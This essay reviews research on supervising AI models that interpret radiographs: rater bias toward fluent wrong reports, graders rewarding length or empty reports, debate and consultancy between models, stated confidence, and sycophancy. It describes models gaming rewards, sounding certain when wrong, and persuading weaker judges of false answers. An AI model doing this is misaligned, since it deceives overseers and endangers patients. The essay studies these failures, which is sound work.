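Raters' mistakes do not cancel out when they are tied to a visible trait, such as confident wording. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of reports, each with one correct and one wrong report. In 80 pairs, both are equally fluent, and raters pick the correct one 75% of the time. In the other 20, the wrong report is fluent and the correct one is plain, and raters pick the wrong one 70% of the time. Overall, they are right on about 66 pairs, which would be good enough for training if their mistakes were random.

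Suppose the reward model gives a fixed number of points for correctness and another for fluency. To fit the 80 equally fluent pairs, correctness must be worth log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10 points. To fit the other 20, fluency must be worth more than correctness by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, so fluency is worth 1.95 points.

| Report | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fluent and correct | 3.04 |
| Fluent and wrong | 1.95 |
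| Plain and correct | 1.10 |
| Plain and wrong | 0 |

Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only help estimate these values more precisely. A majority vote would make things worse, as it does on images that mislead the typical rater.

Training can then exaggerate the raters' preference. Direct preference optimisation has a setting, β, that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If training runs all the way to its optimum, it multiplies the odds that the model writes one report rather than the other by

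(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If a model starts out equally likely to write the fluent wrong report and the plain correct one, training with β = 1 leaves it writing the fluent wrong one 70% of the time, as often as raters chose it. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds become about 4,800 to 1 in favor of the wrong report. Real training usually stops well short of this. A fluent correct report would also earn the highest reward, so training doesn't push a model that can already detect the opacity to leave it out. The danger is greatest when training can easily change a model's wording but can't easily make it better at reading films.

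### Preference training on medical images

In published experiments of this kind, software has often made the choices in place of radiologists, and it too can favour a visible trait such as length. Hein and colleagues used GREEN, a language model that counts matching findings and errors, to pick the better of their model's reports. The chosen and rejected reports differed in average length by only 6.9%. But when the researchers also used GREEN to select the training settings, the model's reports grew from an average of 55.8 words to 140.2, mostly through repetition. The radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words.

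The researchers then selected the settings with a version of GREEN that penalizes reports longer than the radiologist's by dividing their score by their relative length. This brought the average report down to 68.7 words. A developer can easily measure length and adjust a score for it, but would find it much harder to do the same for how confident a report sounds.

With length controlled, the best version of the model averaged 54.6 on a score for naming the right findings, up from 47.9. Its preferences came from BERTScore, a general-purpose measure of text similarity, rather than from GREEN, which was designed for radiology. One radiologist reviewed three cases and found improvements, but Hein and colleagues say larger studies with radiologists are still needed.

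A different reward can make reports too short. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a chest X-ray model for matching the medical terms and relations in the radiologist's report, as measured by RadGraph-F1. Reports shrank from 207 characters to 93. The model's RadGraph-F1 score rose slightly, from 19.0 to 20.1, but its scores on the other six measures got worse. Rewarding RadCliQ, which combines several measures, improved all seven scores, including RadGraph-F1, which rose to 25.8.

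*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of building preferences automatically. In some, the preferred answer was the reference answer, and the rejected one was a copy to which GPT-4o had added false statements. Others kept the text the same and blurred the image with noise, so that the model would learn to rely on the clear image.

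The benefits were small. LLaVA-Med answered 38.7% of questions about medical images correctly before any of this training, 41.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and 42.0% with the best of the nine methods. On chest X-ray reports, seven of the nine made its output less complete than before.

Kim and colleagues also had experts review the errors. The original LLaVA-Med misread the image in 90% of its captions, usually severely. After preference training, severe misreadings fell to 50%, but minor ones rose from 7.5% to about 30%, so roughly 80% of captions still misread the image. The figures for the original model all match whole numbers out of 40, so the sample was probably small. The researchers then built preferences around four common types of visual error, and accuracy on questions was 3.6% higher than with the best of the nine methods. This suggests that preference training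 works better when the two answers differ in what they say about the image.

*Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method that avoids rewarding style. It uses each patient's own report as the preferred answer and a random other patient's report as the rejected one. Every report is as likely to be rejected as preferred, so the preferred and rejected reports are on average equally fluent, long and confident. Some labels are still wrong in a sense, because the rejected report may be just as true if both patients have healthy lungs.

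A radiologist with 15 years of experience compared reports from the original and retrained models on 100 cases, preferring the retrained model's in 33 and the original's in 7, with 60 ties. The result is clear, but it rests on one person's judgement of both quality and completeness. One of the reports that Samokhin and colleagues present as an improvement describes a large right pleural effusion and, in the next clause, a small to moderate one on the same side. The radiologist who originally read that film mentioned no effusion. The added detail makes the report look more thorough, but a lay rater could notice the contradiction. The retrained models' overall scores also fell in three of five comparisons on a dataset with a different reporting style, so part of the gain elsewhere may have come from fitting local reporting habits.

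Preference training works more predictably when the unwanted behaviour is visible in the text. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) describes what its authors believed was the first use of the method on medical vision-language models. They wanted to stop models from comparing a film with earlier examinations the models had invented. Anyone who knows that the model received only one film can check for these comparisons without training in radiology.

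These results have little confirmation from specialists, partly because specialist reviews are expensive. For *DobicVLM* (2026), four Nigerian physicians rated anonymised reports written by models, but only two were radiologists, and the researchers attributed the small number of cases to the cost of such reviews.

### How software compares two reports

The simplest automatic graders count the words that a model's report shares with a radiologist's. They can miss the difference between "a pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". Newer graders split both reports into single statements and ask a language model whether each one has support in the other report. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, describe a version that uses Jev, a model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. If we round those probabilities to 0 or 1, the score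 is

errors = model's statements that the reference contradicts or doesn't mention + reference's statements that the model doesn't mention

Suppose the model writes, "A breathing tube is in place. There is no pleural effusion. The lungs are clear." The radiologist's report mentions the tube, a faint opacity and an enlarged heart. The grader counts one error for calling the lungs clear, which the report contradicts, and one for omitting the enlarged heart. It also counts one for the sentence about the effusion, because the report doesn't mention effusions. That sentence may well be true, since the radiologist may not list normal findings.

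### When the reference author writes differently

*Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such reporting habits affect scores. A language model rewrote radiologists' reports in 12 ways, for example by leaving out normal findings or describing the heart and the space around it together. Thirteen radiologists checked 480 of the rewritten reports against the originals and found a clinically important difference in only 1.2%.

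The scores changed much more than the meaning did. In one case, a model missed a small scar-like nodule but correctly reported that the lining of the lungs was otherwise normal. The report's GREEN score was 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against a shortened reference that summarised the normal findings.

Writing habits can also decide which model looks better. On a standard set of chest X-rays, the model Libra scored significantly higher than CheXOne on RadCliQ when Jeong and colleagues used the original references. When they rewrote the references in 12 ways, Libra scored significantly higher in only two, significantly lower in six, and about the same in four. Small differences in vocabulary contributed to such changes. On another dataset, MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports, and MedGemma-4B in 0.7%. When the references also described the heart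 and the space around it together, MedVersa's score rose and MedGemma-4B's fell.

These results matter for training as well as testing. Among the medical graders, RadCliQ's rankings were typically the most sensitive to rewriting, and RadCliQ also worked best as a reward for Gundersen and colleagues. Their test reports came from a single hospital collection, so some of the improvement may come from matching more closely how that hospital's radiologists write. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) repeats the process, using automatic metrics to compare each new batch of the model's reports with the references and choose the preferences for the next round. Each round could strengthen any habit the metrics reward.

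CRIMSON, a newer grader, was the most stable in Jeong and colleagues' tests, partly because it ignores normal findings, which solves the problem with the effusion sentence above. Its scores still changed somewhat when the reference left out normal findings or listed findings in a different section.

### Grading a report against the image

*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that needs no radiologist's report. For each of 69 findings, a vision-language model, MedGemma-27B, looks at the film and answers whether the finding is present and, as a separate question, whether the chest is free of it. Averaging the two results keeps the estimated probability close to 50% when the model answers yes to both. A second model writes five descriptions of the film, and if four of them mention an effusion without prompting, the estimated probability of an effusion is at least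 80%.

A language model then sorts the report's claims, and each finding with estimated probability b earns these points:

- b − 0.75 if the report says the finding is present
- 0.25 − b if the report says it is absent
- 0 if the report doesn't mention it

If b is 0.9 for an effusion, reporting it adds 0.15 to the score, denying it subtracts 0.65, and leaving it out adds nothing. If b is 0.5, either claim subtracts 0.25, which discourages guessing. The grader gives more weight to findings that matter for the patient's symptoms and to findings the image models are confident about. It then divides the total by the highest score possible for that film, so leaving out a clear effusion lowers the final score.

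RadRef doesn't score which side a finding is on or how severe it is, so a report that puts an effusion on the wrong side of the chest would lose no points for that error.

### How closely graders match radiologists

Researchers usually validate a grader by having radiologists count the errors in a set of reports and checking whether the grader's scores rank the reports in the same order. Huang and colleagues did this on two datasets, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

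| Method | 100 reports (RadEvalX) | 624 reports (RadEvalExpert) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.573 | 0.398 |
| GREEN | 0.448 | 0.180 |
| RadCliQ | 0.375 | 0.143 |
| Number of findings in the two reports | 0.288 | 0.261 |
| BERTScore | 0.107 | 0.034 |

On the larger dataset, counting findings matched the radiologists' ranking better than GREEN did, since a report with more findings has more chances to be wrong. A grader can therefore look fairly good without correctly identifying a single error. The wording of the prompt also affects how well a grader agrees with experts. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026), the same language model's correlation with experts on one dataset ranged from 0.08 to 0.37 across prompts.

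Comparing only reports on the same film removes some of these problems. Schwartz and colleagues tested this on 50 films, each with four candidate reports in which six radiologists had counted errors. When RadRef gave two reports different scores, the report with fewer errors scored higher 73.1% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for GREEN and 76.9% for CRIMSON, both using the radiologist's report. But RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of the pairs. Counting each tie as half right lowers its agreement to 64.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

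The candidate reports in that test were about other patients, and earlier researchers had chosen them for their high scores on automatic metrics. So Schwartz and colleagues also asked two radiologists to mark errors in 100 model-written reports. RadRef's ranking of these reports by omissions matched one radiologist's order 64.1% of the time and the other's only 53.0%. The radiologists matched each other about as often as RadRef matched the first, at 62.7% to 65.6% depending on whose ranking served as the standard.

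Schwartz and colleagues also compared MAIRA-2's reports with a report that contained no findings. The empty report scored higher on 1.0% to 90.7% of films, depending on the grader. If a developer used a grader near the top of that range as a training reward, the model could learn to report almost nothing.

### Can a grader be better than the people who validated it?

A grader doesn't get tired, and random mistakes by individual radiologists can average out in its training, as they can in a reward model's. It may therefore be more accurate than a typical radiologist at spotting errors in reports, but a comparison with radiologists' rankings can't show this.

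Suppose the radiologists in the 50-film test ranked 85% of the pairs correctly. RadRef's 73.1% agreement with them would then mean that it was right about 83% of the time if its errors were independent of theirs, 58% if it shared all of their mistakes, and 88% if it shared none.

Some validations make shared mistakes more likely. The test set for *CRIMSON* (2026) has 100 cases, and three chest and heart radiologists rated each candidate report by how well it matched the reference report. The top rating meant the two were clinically equivalent. CRIMSON agreed with the radiologists almost as well as they agreed with one another, which is good evidence that it can compare two texts. But if the reference report missed an opacity, the top rating would go to a report that missed it too.

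RadRef could catch that opacity because it uses the image. Schwartz and colleagues confirmed that the image matters by giving the grader other patients' films, which clearly lowered its agreement with the radiologists. But RadRef's estimates come from MedGemma, and in the Seoul emergency-department study a model from the same family reported opacities in more than half of the patients whose CT scans showed none. If RadRef's version makes the same error, it will reward false opacities, and a model trained on its scores will learn to report them. The choice of image model also affects agreement, which fell from 73.1% to 68.6% with a different one.

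To find out whether a grader is more accurate than radiologists, a developer needs evidence from outside the radiologists' reports. The Seoul study could supply some, since it has CT scans as well as several reports on each radiograph. For findings visible on the radiograph, the developer could check how often the grader gives the higher score to the report that the CT scan supports, and how often radiologists choose that report.

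## Which aids help a weaker checker judge a stronger model?

A developer could keep lay raters instead of using an automatic grader, and give them aids such as the model's reasoning, a second model's objections, a confidence figure or a box drawn on the image. These aids may improve raters' judgement, or may only make them agree with the model more often. Researchers need an experiment to distinguish these effects.

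### Testing an aid with sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, people without expertise use some aid to supervise a model. Experts grade the result but don't help before then, because the experiment imitates a task for which no expert is available. Kenton and colleagues trace the idea to a 2021 proposal by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues developed and tested in 2022. Bowman's participants talked to an unreliable language model while answering hard multiple-choice questions, and an answer key took the place of expert graders.

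Specialist images suit this design because a model can be better at reading them than a weaker group of people but worse than a stronger one. Datta and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored above trainees and below board-certified radiologists on the first Radiology's Last Exam. Trainees could therefore use an aid to supervise that model, and radiologists could grade the trainees' verdicts.

Suppose lay raters correctly judge 60% of a model's yes-or-no claims about radiographs without an aid and 70% with one, while specialists judge 85% correctly. Then

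share of the gap closed = (70 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 40%

If 80% of the model's claims are true, a rater who approved every claim without looking at the films would score 80%, which is higher than the aided raters scored.

Disagreement among specialists makes the grading less reliable. If the grading specialists mislabel 15% of the claims at random, the three scores fall to 57%, 64% and 74.5%. The aid still closes 40% of the gap, but its measured effect shrinks from ten points to seven, so the researchers need about twice as many claims to detect it.

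Mistakes that the model shares with the graders are worse. If both miss the same faint opacities, lay raters who follow the model's explanations will agree with the graders on those films, and the aid will seem to have closed part of the gap when the raters have only adopted the model's mistake. Researchers can reduce this problem by using films with a same-day CT scan. They could also drop the claims that specialists disagree on, but that would remove many of the faint findings that raters most need help with.

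Few studies seem to have tested whether aids help lay raters judge a stronger model's claims about specialist images. Most evidence on aids comes from studies of physicians with different amounts of training, or from experiments in which one AI model judges others.

### The model's written reasons

Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital studied how a model's reasons affect people who read chest images, and published their results in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers judged 100 cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. They first worked alone, then in a second session saw a model's suggestion and rationale alongside a list of possible diagnoses, according to *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a blog post by RT Medical, which sells to imaging departments.

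Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change. For example, if a reader rejected 20% of correct suggestions and accepted 40% of wrong ones, a better rationale would lower the rejections to about 16% and raise the acceptances to about 53%.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how accurate the model is. If it is right on 76 of 100 cases, the reader accepts about three more correct suggestions and three more wrong ones, compared with one more correct and ten more wrong if it is right on only 27.

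The study used two kinds of AI assistance. GPT-5 scored 76% when given clinical details and a radiologist's written description of each image, while GPT-4o scored 27% when given the same clinical details and the images themselves. AuntMinnie credits the descriptions with the improvement, but the model also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. A developer without specialists also couldn't reproduce the GPT-5 condition, because it requires a radiologist to examine and describe each image.

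In one case, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, for a 50-year-old woman with a solitary fibrous tumour in her chest. Its rationale described where the mass lay and how strongly it showed up on the scan, and scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of the five readers who saw the suggestion accepted it. In another case, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, with a rationale that scored 5. Three of five readers had been wrong on their own, and all five were right after seeing the suggestion. Someone who could judge only the writing would have had little reason to treat the two suggestions differently.

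Readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), and readers who were more confident in their own judgement also accepted fewer (odds ratio 0.80). Lay raters have neither advantage, and even the least expert readers in the study presumably knew far more about chest scans than a typical lay rater does. The figures therefore probably understate how easily a good rationale could mislead a lay rater.

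A larger experiment seems to show the opposite. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 quiz cases. One group worked unaided. The other three saw GPT-4's advice as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The group with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the unaided group and 7.2 points higher than the group given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

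Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

| Form of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's accuracy | How often radiologists followed it when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

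Radiologists followed wrong advice as often with the step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. This comparison is rough because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always the same ones. The step-by-step group also received better advice, but it still led after a regression adjusted for whether the advice was right. When the researchers kept only the cases on which the advice was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the benefit of the step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They point out that this also removed the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

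The checker can also describe the image and let the model reason from the description. For the preprint *The Expertise Paradox*, 12 readers described the main finding on 40 complex brain MRI cases and named their three most likely diagnoses before getting a model's help. Four were neuroradiologists and the rest were in training. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, which appears to cover the same study, reports that less experienced readers gained the most from the model. However, the model was more accurate when it worked from an experienced reader's description. A lay rater would have the most to gain from this help but might only be able to write "white patch on the left", from which a model can infer very little.

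### Two models arguing over an image

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. The hope is that if one model invents a fracture, the other will expose it. Adhikari and Lapata tried this with a judge that could not see the image:

1. Two vision-language models answer a question about an image. If they agree, there is no debate.
2. If they disagree, each describes the image and argues for its own answer over two rounds.
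3. The judge, a text-only language model, rates the debaters' premises and checks them against each debater's own description.
4. The judge picks an answer. On multiple-choice questions, it may reject both.

Adhikari and Lapata compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer and the judge questions it. Each model defended the answer it had actually given, whereas in earlier debate experiments researchers often told a model which side to defend. The table shows accuracy on the questions the models disagreed about, which came from three general benchmarks.

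| Model | Its own answers | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

The 29-point gain for Molmo-O overstates what debate added, because its opponents were better and simply adopting their answers would have helped. The 5.5-point gain over Qwen2.5-VL is a better measure, and consultancy produced almost as large a gain. When Molmo-O debated the much more accurate Qwen2.5-VL on one benchmark, the final answers got worse.

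Some of the gain may also have come from the judge's own reasoning. The judge had 32 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for each debater, and models can answer many benchmark questions without seeing the image. The main comparison doesn't show how the judge would have scored from the question alone.

In debate, models won roughly as often as they were right, whereas in consultancy every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right. Adhikari and Lapata also trained an older model, LLaVA-1.5, on the judge's written reasoning. Its average score rose from 45.3% to 52.1% with reasoning from debates and fell to 43.4% with reasoning from consultancy. This gives developers who train on a judge's verdicts some reason to prefer debate.

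### What a judge without the image can detect

Suppose one model reports a faint opacity in the lower right lung, and another replies that the lungs are clear and the pale area is an overlapping rib. A judge without the image can notice if the first model later places the opacity in the left lung, or calls the heart enlarged after describing it as normal. The judge can also reject an argument that wouldn't support the answer even if its claims were true. A lay rater could make these checks too.

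But if each model's account is consistent, the judge can't determine whether the pale area is an opacity or a rib. In Adhikari and Lapata's experiment, the judge's instructions to treat more detailed premises as more credible may even have favoured the wrong model. A model that invents an opacity can also invent its size and shape, while a model that correctly reports none has less to describe. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent but false description can mislead the judge.

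The judge also never reviews mistakes that both models make. Suppose each model is right on 80 of 100 films and their errors are independent. They will both be wrong on four films and disagree on 32. A judge who settles 60% of the disagreements correctly raises accuracy from 80% to about 83%. If the models share more of their errors, so that both are wrong on 12 films and they disagree on 16, the same judge raises accuracy to only about 82%.

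Debate did not clearly help a judge who could see the image in an experiment by Kenton and colleagues. The experiment used 128 college-level questions with images, each with one right and one wrong answer. The difference between judging after a debate and answering directly could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). The judge did significantly worse with consultancy than with either of these methods, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

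That experiment provides little evidence about weaker judges, because Gemini Pro 1.5, the only model in the study that accepted images, was both judge and debater. On text tasks, the researchers also used weaker judges and let one model choose which side to argue. Judges that heard only that model were usually convinced, even when it had chosen the wrong side. When they also heard an opponent, they caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected some right ones.

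Neither study used human judges. A lay rater with a radiograph could look at the spot the debaters are arguing about but often could not tell who is right.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A rater who can't check a claim might still use the model's stated confidence to decide whether to trust it. Radiology's Last Exam 2.0 tests how well models judge whether their own answers are right. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the researchers gave 16 models and a panel of radiologists 200 cases. Each answer came with a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and "I don't know" was allowed. High-confidence answers earned full points if right and lost the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero.

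The radiologists scored 988.7 points out of a possible 2,000. Claude Fable 5, the best model on this measure, scored 758. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would have to be right about 75% of the time to match the radiologists and 69% to match the model. Counting only right answers, Gemini 3 Pro was the top model and was close to the radiologists. Several leading models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and the researchers say several would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

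The scoring rule discourages wild guesses, but it may not reward a model for saying exactly how sure it is. If an answer puts s points at stake and is right with probability p, then

expected score = ps − (1 − p)s = s(2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 0.5, and it grows with s. If gains and losses match at every level of confidence, a model with a 55% chance of being right gets its highest expected score by claiming to be certain. Training a model on this score could therefore teach it to sound certain about claims that are only slightly more likely to be true than false, so the score is safer for testing models than for training them.

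Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, used a rule without this problem to train ConRad, a version of a small MedGemma model. In one setting, ConRad writes a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a chest X-ray report. If c is that confidence as a fraction, and f is 1 when the radiologist's report supports the sentence and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is proportional to

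f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)

A model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 0.6 gives an expected reward of −0.67, and stating 0.9 gives −0.98. The researchers rewarded only the confidence figures so that training would not change the quality of the reports.

Before training, the model was confident about nearly everything. Afterwards, its confidence said more about which sentences the radiologist's report supported.

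| Stated confidence | Before training: sentences | Supported | After training: sentences | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 6,131 | 42.5% | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| 6 or more | 6,081 | 42.6% | 4,634 | 47.1% |
| 8 or more | 5,128 | 44.7% | 2,106 | 56.0% |
| 10 | 1,379 | 44.7% | 53 | 64.2% |

The radiologist's report didn't support about a third of even the sentences that the model rated 10, or full confidence. Some of those may have been true normal findings that the radiologist had left out, but a lay rater still shouldn't approve a sentence just because the model gave it a 10.

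The confidence scores might be more useful for deciding what to send to a specialist. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest flagging doubtful sentences for review. Based on the table, sentences with a confidence below 6 made up 27% of the text and contained 33% of the unsupported sentences. A specialist who reviewed only those would find slightly more unsupported sentences than in a random selection of the same size, but would miss the other two thirds.

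In a small clinical test, three raters judged every sentence in 50 reports, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score for each report. ConRad's confidence in the whole report had a correlation of 0.27 with that score, up from 0.07 before training. ConRad ranked a report that was acceptable throughout above one that wasn't 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe the scores as "well aligned" with clinicians' judgement, which overstates these results. They didn't report how ConRad's confidence in individual sentences compared with the clinicians' ratings of them.

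A developer can also correct a model's confidence afterwards. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on questions about medical images and found all of them overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 65.1% of the time, but its average confidence, measured by how consistently it repeated an answer, was 95.4%. Larger models weren't reliably better calibrated, and asking models to reason step by step helped little.

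A simple formula, fitted to questions with known answers, removed most of the error in the averages. It might turn every "95%" into "65%", but it keeps the answers in the same order. A confident mistake still ranks above a hesitant correct answer, so the formula doesn't help a rater decide which claims to doubt. Byun and colleagues changed the order by adding a measure of whether an answer was based on the image. Existing methods measure this by altering the image and comparing the model's outputs, much as in an image-swap test. Adding the measure raised the chance that a right answer ranked above a wrong one by an average of 5.3 percentage points.

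The wording of a question can also make a model's stated confidence a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes models that received misleading hints about dental and jaw cases. When the hint seemed to come from an authority, average stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A rater who asks "A radiologist says this is a cyst, is that right?" should probably ignore how sure the model sounds.

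### Marking the spot

A box or heat map shows a checker where to look, which can help people who already know something about radiographs. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which internal medicine and emergency physicians read chest X-rays significantly more accurately after seeing AI annotations. Radiologists became more confident, but their accuracy improved only slightly, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

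Marks can also make people trust wrong advice. The Radiological Society of North America warns in a 2024 press release, *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, that radiologists and other physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray. In Xu and colleagues' melanoma experiment, heat maps did not help laypeople catch the AI's mistakes.

A lay rater can use a box to check some of the wording. If the model reports an opacity in the lower right lung, the box should be low in the image and, if the film is displayed conventionally, on the left of the screen. A box over the shoulder would be a good reason to reject the sentence. But even when the box is in the right place, the rater still has to judge whether it contains an opacity.

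Examples might help a rater decide whether the area in a box shows an opacity, which the box alone leaves unexplained. The developer could show the rater the same part of the lung on several films with an opacity and several without. In the melanoma experiment, the similar images shown with a verdict all had the same diagnosis as that verdict, so participants couldn't compare them with images that had a different diagnosis. Showing both kinds would give the rater a basis for rejecting the model's claim, although faint opacities would still be hard to recognise.

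A developer can test whether boxes help raters check claims or only persuade them. Specialists would choose some films with a real opacity and some clear films, and the developer would attach the same sentence reporting an opacity, with a plausible box, to each. If raters approve the sentence equally often on both kinds of film, the boxes aren't helping them see the opacity. The test can't cover findings the model never mentioned, because those would have no box. A rater who looks only where the model points is unlikely to find them.
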